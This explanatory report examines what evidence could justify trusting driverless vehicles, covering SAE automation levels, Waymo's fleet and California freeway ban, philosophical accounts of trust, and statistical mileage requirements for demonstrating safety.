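# Trust in autonomous vehicles: what evidence could justify driving without human intervention

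## Cars that drive with nobody able to take over

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software steer, brake, accelerate, and track and respond to surrounding traffic. Many new cars do some of this work while a driver watches. Far fewer do all of it on public streets, carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. When something breaks in one of those cars, nobody aboard is responsible for steering it to safety. The passengers and everyone else on the road rely on engineering they cannot check themselves, and somebody has to decide beforehand that this reliance is justified.

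Driverless service is already a sizable business. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, single out two robotaxi operators, Baidu's Apollo in China and Waymo in the United States. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was running in 15 US cities by mid-November 2026, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The company does not disclose its fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's estimates, cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix and over 300 in Austin. Smaller fleets in places such as Atlanta, Miami and Nashville bring the total to at least about 3,600. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, as Hubbard (2026) reports from state data in *Waymo's California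 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state that quarter, nearly half of them with no rider aboard. By late October the company had passed 300 million autonomous miles overall, according to Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, and it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Freight companies also want driverless vehicles on highways. In April 2025 Aurora Innovation, a developer of automated trucks, was preparing to send semi-trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?*.

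### The levels of driving automation

Engineers and lawmakers usually describe these vehicles with a six-level scale from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers that writes technical standards. The levels differ in how they divide the tasks of driving between a person and the vehicle.

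| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Coping when the system cannot continue | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
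| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

A Level 2 car can hold its lane and its distance from the car in front, but it cannot recognize some events, so the driver has to supervise throughout. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, gives a good rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At Level 3 the person may stop watching, but must stay able to respond when the car issues a request to intervene. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, so anyone in the front seat is a passenger and may be asleep.

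SAE International calls the automatic handling of failures the primary difference between Levels 3 and 4, and it matters more for trust than anything else in the table. In a supervised car, harm usually takes two failures, one by the machine and one by the person who should have caught it. Without that person, the machine has to handle all its own failures, including those its designers did not foresee. A car that can do this only sometimes does not qualify as Level 4. For example, some cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder next to them, but they remain Level 3 because they still need a person to take over on roads without a shoulder.

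The manufacturer assigns a feature's level, which records what the feature was designed to do rather than how well it performed in a test. SAE International states that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level. A company that announces a Level 4 car has therefore stated its intention without offering evidence that the car fulfills it. For the same reason, a prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a human sits at the wheel during testing, ready to intervene.

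### The working vocabulary

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task while engaged. The term covers Levels 3 to 5, but not the driver-support features at lower levels.

Every Level 4 system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, speeds, weather and hours for which its makers designed it. The domain can be tiny, as in one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades without solving the much harder problem of driving on city streets. A safety claim or safety record for an ADS means little unless it specifies the domain, because miles driven on dry suburban roads, for example, are weak evidence of safety in snow.

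A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the vehicle during testing, watches the system and can take control (SAE International writes "test driver"). Driverless operation, which the industry also calls rider-only operation, begins when no human has the job of taking over, either in the vehicle or from a remote desk. The condition includes remote desks because a car with an empty driver's seat can still depend on a person elsewhere. SAE International's definition of driverless operation is looser and allows for a Level 3 vehicle with nobody at the wheel and a remote person standing by to drive it over a wireless link.

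In remote assistance, a distant person sends advice or confirmation while the ADS continues to do all the driving. For example, if a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over, a remote assistant can look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the car that it may proceed. Such help is routine. Hubbard's figures put it at about 4 stops per 100 rides in Waymo's California service. This help is also one reason SAE International advises against the word "autonomous", which obscures how much a vehicle depends on outside communication.

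The last term is the minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that the vehicle must reach by itself when it cannot or should not continue the trip. For example, a part may have failed, or a storm may have taken the vehicle outside its operational design domain.

### When a sensor fails at speed

An automated car whose forward radar stops working at 65 miles an hour in the middle lane of a freeway is covering about 95 feet every second.

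With a safety driver aboard, the ADS may detect the fault and sound an alert, or the driver may notice first that the car is closing too fast on the truck ahead. The driver then takes the wheel, brakes and moves onto the shoulder, or drives back to the depot if the car still handles normally. The ADS needs to provide at most a warning and a little time. In SAE International's version of this case, the ADS of a Level 3 car issues a request to intervene, then keeps driving for several seconds while it slows down. The car could travel nearly 480 feet in five seconds. Even if the ADS gives no warning, an alert driver may still prevent a crash.

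When nobody can take over, the car's software has to handle faults itself. It must first detect the fault, which is much harder when a radar keeps sending plausible but wrong readings than when it goes dead. It then has to work out what the remaining sensors can still cover and drive on with those, because a car at freeway speed needs to perceive its surroundings to stop without hitting something. The car has to find a gap in the next lane, reach the shoulder if there is one, stop, switch on the hazard lights and call for help. This kind of response assumes spare equipment. In SAE International's examples for Level 4, a car that loses a computing module switches to a redundant one, and a car that loses its main electrical supply runs on a backup. A remote assistant can't substitute for any of this, because remote assistance helps a car continue its trip after it has met something it cannot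 manage, and by definition does not include emergency steering.

There may still be danger after a car reaches the minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin, who listed nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop itself, including faulty sensors, point out that this condition is only the one with the least risk in the circumstances. If the shoulder is blocked, that may mean stopping in a live lane. Some failures, such as the loss of both main and backup power, prevent the ADS from bringing the car to a minimal risk condition at all. The vehicle may have a cruder mechanism, separate from the ADS, that then stops it wherever it is.

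A person can become involved again once the car has stopped. Under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own self-checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. In the seconds between the fault and the stop, however, safety depends on what engineers built and tested beforehand.

### Evidence that arrives too late

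Before a company removes the person who can take over from the car, passengers and regulators want evidence that the car can manage alone, and the company should want it too. The most direct evidence would be a long record of driverless operation, but that record cannot begin until somebody permits driverless operation, so it is not available when the first decision has to be made.

Testing with a safety driver fills part of the gap, but it doesn't show what the ADS would have done if the driver hadn't stepped in. In the radar example, the log of the supervised trip shows the human driver pulling over to the shoulder, so engineers have to reconstruct afterwards whether the ADS would have got there unaided. The sooner safety drivers step in, the more engineers have to reconstruct. A company could get the missing evidence by telling its safety drivers not to intervene, but it would then lose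 the protection they were there to provide.

A second gap is that supervised testing may rarely exercise a car's response to failure. SAE International treats this response and ordinary driving as distinct functions, and notes that a system capable of one is not necessarily capable of the other. An enormous number of smooth supervised miles could therefore be good evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about whether the car can handle failures without a human, which is what sets a driverless car apart.

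Developers can reduce the problem by expanding in small steps. Waymo opened its Dallas service to the general public in August 2026. According to its *From the road* (2026), the company planned driverless tests on the city's freeways as the last stage before carrying public riders on them. Such tests avoid putting riders at risk, but other people still share the freeway with a car that has no driverless record on those roads yet.

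The problem also comes back after launch, whenever a company wants to enter a new domain or return to an old one. Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred them from California freeways, effective November 11, 2026. Paoletto reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the department found such incursions kept recurring despite earlier corrective measures. A separate incident involved Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280. To resume, Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. In the meantime it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, so much of the new evidence for driverless operation will have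 to come from supervised driving.

Justified trust is still possible without this record. Engineers can deliberately disable a radar on a closed track, simulate the failure thousands of times, or try to prove mathematically that the car will keep a safe distance. The evidence from each method is only as good as the resemblance between the track, simulation or mathematical model and the road.

### How safe, how known, how safe enough

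Disputes about driverless cars tend to run together three questions that call for different kinds of answer.

How safe a system is and how much people can know about its safety are separate questions. Its safety is how often a particular version of the software, on particular roads, will hurt someone, which is a fact even if nobody ever finds it out. What people can conclude about that rate, and with how much confidence, depends on evidence such as tests and driving records. A car might be far safer than human drivers on its first day of service while its maker has no good grounds for saying so, and another company might have excellent evidence that its car is mediocre.

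Data alone cannot settle how safe a driverless car must be, because the answer depends on how much risk people should accept and for whose benefit. According to Axios, the usual standard is that the car be better than a human driver. That standard does not specify whether the human is tired or sober and attentive, whether to count only deaths or also minor collisions, or who decides if a car meets it. Axios noted in 2025 that, in the absence of federal rules on autonomy, American companies in effect decided for themselves when their cars were safe enough.

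The California freeway dispute involves all three. Waymo stresses that the incidents near the construction site caused no injuries or collisions, while the Department of Motor Vehicles sees an "imminent hazard to public safety". Even if they agreed about every movement the cars made, they could still disagree about what a harmless incursion implies about the risk of the next one, or about how many incursions a state should tolerate.

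The stricter the safety requirement, the harder it is to know whether a car meets it, because the evidence has to rule out rarer failures, which testing is less likely to find.

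## How people earn each other's trust and what a machine can earn

Passengers accept a human driver on much less evidence than they would want from a driverless car. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the essay that shaped most later philosophy of trust, Baier observes that people put their bodily safety into the hands of pilots, drivers and doctors "with scarcely any sense of recklessness". A taxi passenger has usually never met the driver and knows nothing about the driver's crash record. If the passenger's confidence is still reasonable, something other than statistics supports it, and a driverless car may not have the same support.

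### Cooperation between people who expect to meet again

Game theorists have shown how people who care only about themselves can come to treat each other well. Their standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a reward, R. If both defect, each gets a lower payoff, P. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the highest payoff, T (for temptation), and the cooperator gets the lowest, S. The political scientist Robert Axelrod set T at 5, R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0 in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the book that made the model famous.

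In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two rational players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Repetition can change this. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, and after that defect forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. How they value the future depends on a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, which is the worth today of one point in the next round. It is low if the players are impatient, or if there may not be a next round. Cooperating forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds when the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging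 gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's numbers, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, cooperation and defection are each worth 6 points. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14, while at 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25.

Cooperation here depends on both future dealings and the power to retaliate. If δ is zero, a defector has nothing to lose. If the victim cannot retaliate, so that the defector still collects 3 in every later round, P in the formula rises to 3 and the threshold to 1, which no player who discounts the future can meet. The retaliation need not be permanent. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won two computer tournaments that Axelrod held around 1980. Repetition does not guarantee cooperation, however. If both players always defect, neither gains by changing alone.

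The player in this game is the company that runs a driverless car, not the car itself. The car's software does not weigh next month's rides against a shortcut today, and it will steer the same way tomorrow even if a passenger vows never to ride again. Waymo's business, however, depends on riders coming back, and California showed that it could retaliate too by barring the company's cars from freeways.

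Even for the company, the model fits imperfectly. It assumes that each player sees what the other did, but a company that skimped on testing might raise its crash rate by an amount no passenger would notice for years. Pedestrians can't retaliate by refusing to ride. A company that is running out of money may care very little about next year. The threat of retaliation can only make a company want to be safe, and engineers who want that very badly may still release a car that misreads a construction site.

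### What trust adds to reliance

Many scholars would say that the repeated game explains cooperation but not trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. The threat of punishment removes the risk, so the employee doesn't need to trust the colleague. Similarly, a regulator that controls a robotaxi company's permit might get safe behavior from the company without trusting it.

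Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three qualities that people look for in each other. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do the other person good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a manager may be expert and honest but feel no attachment to an employee, and so use the employee's confided mistakes to benefit the company.

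Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance: people who trust depend on somebody's goodwill and can be betrayed, while people who merely rely can at most be disappointed. The philosopher Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbors used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them. In practice the two attitudes mix. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust the shopkeeper not to want anyone harmed.

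The political scientist Russell Hardin thinks the extra ingredient is the trusted person's own interest. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he explains that I trust you because "You value the continuation of our relationship" and so have your own interest in looking after my interests. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. It resembles the repeated game, but *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) points out that Hardin requires the person who trusts to believe that the other has the right motives, as well as to predict their behavior accurately.

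| Account | The car | The company behind it | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier: depending on goodwill | Has no goodwill, so it can disappoint but not betray | Can betray riders, who may also rely on its wish for profit | Can betray a public that counts on its care |
| Hardin: the other's interest includes one's own | Has no interests | Wants riders to return; has weaker ties to bystanders | Wants to avoid blame for deaths, and perhaps for delay |
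| Mayer and colleagues: ability, benevolence, integrity | Ability only | All three apply | All three apply; ability may suffer if the company holds most of the data |

Philosophers have found weaknesses in these accounts that matter for companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* tests Hardin's view with the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why. A robotaxi company could likewise look after its riders' interests only where riders would notice. Baier's view, by contrast, seems to demand too much. People trust strangers without assuming goodwill, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional.

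Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, avoids both problems by defining trust as believing that someone has a commitment and relying on them to meet it. Her account fits companies and regulators better than one based on goodwill. A robotaxi company makes commitments when it accepts the conditions of a permit or publishes a safety policy, and outsiders can check whether it keeps them.

### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

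*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust. Ryan finds five parts in trust between people. Three can apply to a self-driving car, since a passenger can have confidence in it, believe that it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. Ryan argues that the other two do not apply, because the car cannot betray anyone and has no motive of the right kind, such as goodwill or a sense of obligation. Ryan discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's thought experiment, in which a robot chauffeur will not run a red light although its owner's wife urgently needs a hospital. The owner feels let down, but even Tavani concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its program left it no choice.

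Part of the argument is that calling the car itself trustworthy may make it easier for its maker to avoid blame when something goes wrong. Ryan thinks that if a Level 4 or 5 car causes a crash through its own faulty decision, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to deny responsibility on the ground that the car was acting autonomously. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) reach a similar view about AI in general in *Honesty and Its Limits*. They adopt Hawley's account of trust, define honesty in terms of trust, and conclude that honesty applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons.

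In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that philosophers define trust too narrowly. Climbers say they trust a rope, and they feel something much stronger than disappointment when it fails. On Nguyen's account, people trust a thing in this sense when they rely on it and have stopped asking whether it will hold. People walking on firm ground trust it in this way because they can think about other things, but someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground while testing every step. Nguyen rejects the objection that trust in a rope is really trust in its makers, because a climber wondering about an old rope cares only about what that particular rope has been through, not what the manufacturer intended.

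Nguyen presents this as one form of trust among several, and it describes a passenger asleep in a robotaxi very well. It does not help to justify sleeping there, because people can stop asking whether the car is safe without having a good answer. The two sides are closer on justification than they seem, since for both the only thing to show about the car is that it works. Ryan is more useful on who has to answer for a failure. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a sensible division, the "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. This division calls for evidence that the car drives safely and that the company tells the truth and keeps its commitments.

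### Why a little evidence goes a long way with people

A human driver who copes well with one construction zone will probably cope with another that looks quite different. A driver who stops for a worker holding a stop sign, for example, will very likely stop for one waving a jacket. We can generalize this way because people share the same senses and spend their lives learning to understand what others are doing, which is also part of the reason a licensing test can be so short. An ADS is built differently, so it may lack abilities that almost every licensed adult has. For example, the Waymo cars that entered the closed construction area belonged to a fleet with years of highway experience.

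Such gaps surprise people because of how they form trust. They form much of it by analogy, according to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of the psychological research. People trust an engineer they have never met because they know what training and regulation stand behind engineers as a group. Such trust can fail in abnormal situations, or when people have put someone or something in the wrong category. A car that merges politely and waits for pedestrians resembles a careful human driver, so passengers may credit it with everything else a careful driver knows.

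A human driver also risks death in a crash and prison for recklessness, so passengers can count on the driver to share their strong interest in arriving safely, even if they know nothing about the driver's character. Software does not fear death or prison, but its designers can program it to assign a very large penalty to collisions. Passengers then depend on the designers to have set that penalty sensibly and on the software to recognize an impending collision.

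Lee and See add that trust between people goes both ways. Each person knows that the other is forming an opinion of them, and may behave well to earn a good one. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some were told the pump would go to an automatic controller and others to a human operator, but the same automatic controller ran it in both cases. Participants who thought they seemed untrustworthy were more likely to hand over control to the supposed human. How trustworthy they thought they seemed made no such difference with the automatic controller, and the decision depended more on how much they trusted it.

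People also change slowly. A colleague who has driven carefully for ten years is unlikely to start driving differently overnight, so old evidence remains good. A software update can change overnight how an ADS judges gaps in traffic or interprets hand signals, while the car looks the same and keeps its name. Strictly speaking, a driving record is evidence only about the software release that produced it. But most updates presumably leave most of the driving unchanged, so discarding the whole record after each one would be as mistaken as keeping all of it. How much of the record still applies depends on what the engineers changed. Passengers cannot inspect those changes, whereas Nguyen's climber can inspect the rope.

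### One driver in thousands of cars

Different human drivers make largely independent errors. If one taxi driver misjudges a junction, the next one probably won't. But robotaxis running the same software release would make essentially the same decision if they received the same inputs, so one car's error could recur across the whole fleet.

When cars share software, the number of errors can vary much more than it does among human drivers. Suppose 1,000 vehicles come across a new type of temporary road sign. If each has a human driver with an independent 1 percent chance of misreading it, the expected number of errors is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the cars instead run the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that they all misread the sign and a 99 percent chance that none does, the expected number is still 10, but the standard deviation is nearly 100.

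Real fleets fall between these extremes, since light, traffic and dirt on the sensors vary from car to car. Human errors are not fully independent either, because ice or a badly marked exit can catch many drivers on the same morning. But two fleets with the same average error rate can pose very different risks, depending on how often their cars fail together. Other road users can often make up for one person's mistake, but they would find it much harder to cope if every robotaxi in a district stopped in its lane at once.

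A shared driver has advantages too. Every mile that any car drives on a software release adds to a single record, whereas one taxi driver's record reveals little about the firm's other drivers. When engineers fix a fault, they can fix it in all the cars. Penalties also have to apply to all the cars, so California would have achieved little by banning only the three that drove into the construction site.

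### Records and candor

A track record is the basis for human trust that carries over most easily to a car. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. A track record is evidence of performance, but it takes many miles to prove anything about rare crashes. Trust that rests on only one kind of information also tends to be volatile, so people who know only that the cars have not crashed may lose confidence after a single crash.

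Openness about faults also carries over from people to machines, though the company has to provide it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues call an act honest insofar as it gives somebody objective reasons to trust the person who does it. In one of their examples, a businessman notices that a draft contract gives him 17 percent of his partner's profits when they had agreed on 16. He points this out although he has no duty to, which gives his partner reason to trust him with more than the contract covers.

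A robotaxi company is in much the same position when its engineers discover a dangerous fault that no outsider has noticed. The company sacrifices something by reporting the fault, which gives regulators a reason to believe its other reports. A report required by law is weaker evidence of honesty, because fear of a penalty would explain it equally well. Voluntary reports can also mislead, since a company might admit small faults to draw attention away from a large one. Regulators therefore need some way to check the vehicle logs themselves.

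A company that discloses its faults may also, for a while, have less public trust than one that hides them. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), which draws on interviews with riders, found that the absence of negative news, especially about accidents, gave people a baseline of trust.

### Trust that matches what the car can do

Trust can therefore be too high as well as too low. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and leads people to misuse it. The pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control as it flew the plane into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

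Two finer aspects of calibration are resolution, or how clearly trust distinguishes between better and worse systems, and specificity, or how closely it follows a particular function or moment, for example by falling when heavy rain begins. A trusting temperament differs from overtrust. In one experiment that Lee and See report, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others caught 18.7 percent.

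In a Level 2 car, the person at the wheel has to judge from minute to minute how far to trust the system. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta. Users could easily get around the check for hands on the wheel. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or the limits were unclear. Professionals who know a system's defects may rely on it less. In another 2023 study, by Chu and colleagues, 26 safety drivers described how they had learned to brake, steer or take over early.

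Passengers in a driverless car have nothing to supervise, and the company decides through the operational design domain whether the car goes out in heavy rain. Overtrust may therefore be more dangerous outside the car, for instance when a pedestrian steps into the road certain that the car will stop. Distrust can also cause harm, for instance when someone turns down a safe robotaxi and rides home with a drunk friend.

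Riders in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* adjusted their trust to conditions. One trusted the car more in sunshine because rain would affect its cameras and sensors. Riders also gained trust through repeated trips, and some trusted the car partly because of government oversight. Blind and low-vision people already depend on drivers they cannot watch. As one said in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), "We hand over trust to somebody else every day." For some, this made a driverless car seem less strange, though another expected to need time to build up confidence in it.

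Interviews like these reveal where trust comes from, but they cannot show whether anyone trusts too much or too little, because that would require measuring how safe the cars were. *The more you know* (2019) describes the ideal as an exact match between a user's trust and the system's objective capabilities. No passenger could get close to that match just by riding. A commuter who takes two five-mile trips on each of 250 working days covers 2,500 miles in a year. If one company's cars have a serious crash every million miles and another's every ten million, the commuter's chance of being in one that year is about 0.25 percent with the first company and 0.025 percent with the second. Nearly all customers of both companies will finish the year without being in a serious crash, although one service is ten times as dangerous. Passengers can judge how smooth a ride is, but to learn how often serious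 crashes happen, they depend on someone who can count them across the whole fleet.

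## What miles on the road can prove

A fleet's crash record has to cover enough miles to be meaningful. This is hard to achieve for deaths because human drivers very rarely kill anyone in a given mile. NHTSA (2026), the US highway safety agency, estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one in about 91 million. Ordinary drivers would have about a nine in ten chance of covering 10 million miles without a death, so a fleet that does the same has produced little evidence that it is safer than they are.

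### The bound for failure-free driving

The simplest calculation assumes that a car has the same small probability F of a failure, such as a death, in every mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The car's reliability R, its chance of getting through one mile without a failure, is then 1 − F. Its chance of getting through n miles in a row is Rⁿ. If that chance is small, a clean record over n miles is strong evidence that the true failure rate is below F. Statisticians express the strength of the evidence as a confidence level:

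C = 1 − Rⁿ.

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the number of clean miles for a chosen level of confidence:

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

When F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3. At 95 percent confidence, therefore,

n ≈ 3/F.

Rearranged, the formula gives 3/n as the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with n miles without a failure. A car with a true rate of 3/n would have had only a 5 percent chance of such a record. This does not mean that this particular car has a 95 percent chance of being good, because that also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test.

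*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this formula to the American death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement drops to 64 million miles at 50 percent confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, and rises to 422 million at 99 percent.

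With the 2025 death rate, the requirement is 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*, a separate series, puts the rate for the first half of the year at 1.12, which would lower it to 267 million.

The required mileage has barely changed in ten years, but the fleets are now much larger. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 test cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, would cover 272 million miles in about two years at its recent California pace of 33.3 million a quarter. However, most driverless miles are driven in a service already open to the public, so they come too late to inform the decision to launch it.

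Waymo's more than 300 million autonomous miles do not settle the question by themselves either, because the formula's requirement of 272 million miles assumes a single unchanging driver and no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 431 million miles, and two raise it to about 572 million. The count must include deaths that were someone else's fault, because the human rate includes them too.

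### Measuring a rate and beating one

A record with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, testers have to wait for failures. With x failures, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate, so getting within 20 percent takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to cover 8.8 billion miles before 96 people had died, which would take their 100 cars 400 years. Because 96 people would die during such a test, nobody could use it to decide whether to launch.

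Showing that a car beats human drivers takes a different calculation. Let H be the human death rate and A the car's true rate. If testers want 95 percent confidence, and also an 80 percent chance that a car which really is better will pass, the number of miles is

n = A × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(H − A)]².

The requirement is 11.3 billion miles for a car that is 20 percent safer than human drivers, and 215 billion for one that is 5 percent safer. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion for the 20 percent case, but at that distance the car would have only a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Even at Waymo's California pace, 11.3 billion miles would take about 85 years.

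Larger improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate because the required mileage falls with the square of the gap H − A, but a car that halved the death rate would still need more than a billion miles. These figures are also optimistic because they are based on a human rate that is exactly known and fixed. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and much of the fall came from better vehicle designs. A driverless car that matched the human rate when it was tested could therefore be less safe than human-driven cars a decade later.

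### Why injuries settle sooner than deaths

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same methods give results after far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock's figures, all at 95 percent confidence, show the difference:

| What testers want to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
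| Rate measured to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent lower than the human rate, with 80 percent power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The evidence on Waymo's safety became more detailed as its cars drove more miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes work by Kusano and colleagues, who found far fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles than in human benchmarks. At 56.7 million miles, they could compare eleven types of crash separately. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in insurance data, the difference in injury claims was statistically significant at 25.3 million miles.

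The same calculation applies to airbag deployments. If human drivers set off an airbag once every million miles, to take a round number, about 3 million miles without a deployment would be enough for the basic bound. An airbag either fires or it doesn't, so the count depends less on whether anybody calls the police. People leave many injuries and crashes unreported, and Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true human rates could be 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. If a company reports every minor crash while human drivers report only about half of theirs, its vehicles will look worse by comparison than they should.

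Inferring deaths from injuries requires a further assumption, that injuries are equally likely to be fatal whoever is driving. Among human drivers, there is about one death for every 71 reported injuries. If a driverless fleet had 80 percent fewer injuries per mile and this ratio held, its death rate would also be 80 percent lower, or about 0.22 per 100 million miles.

The ratio may not hold. Kusano and colleagues found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that the mix of crash types differs between automated vehicles and human drivers. Some types of crash are deadlier than others, so a different mix probably changes the ratio, and could raise or lower it.

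A rare but deadly fault would be even harder to detect. Suppose the fleet with 80 percent fewer injuries, about 15 per 100 million miles, also has a software fault that kills one more person over that distance. Its casualty count would rise from about 15 to 16, which chance could easily explain, but its death rate would rise from 0.22 to 1.22, which is worse than the human rate. Injury data are good evidence about common kinds of crash, but someone has to look directly for the faults that cause rare ones.

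### What the evidence before launch adds

The calculations so far have assumed that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. Companies developing these cars also have simulations, track tests and analyses of the design, and Bayesian statistics can combine these with the miles. An assessor first assigns probabilities, called the prior, to possible failure rates, then updates them according to how well each rate predicts what happened on the road.

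Suppose that, before any driving, an assessor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a car's death rate is 0.1 per 100 million miles and a 10 percent chance that it is 2. The car then drives 100 million miles without a death. The probability of this is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, at the lower rate and e^(−2), or about 0.135, at the higher rate. Multiplying each by its prior probability gives 0.814 for the lower rate and 0.0135 for the higher rate, which add up to about 0.828. The probability of the higher rate has therefore fallen from 10 percent to 0.0135/0.828, or about 1.6 percent.

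Applied to the same 100 million miles, the formula for failure-free driving would show only that the death rate is probably below 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Because the miles are the same, all the extra assurance comes from the prior. If the assessor had started with even odds, the probability of the bad hypothesis would still be 13 percent after those miles. If the assessor had started at 10 percent, a single death during those miles would raise the probability to about 25 percent.

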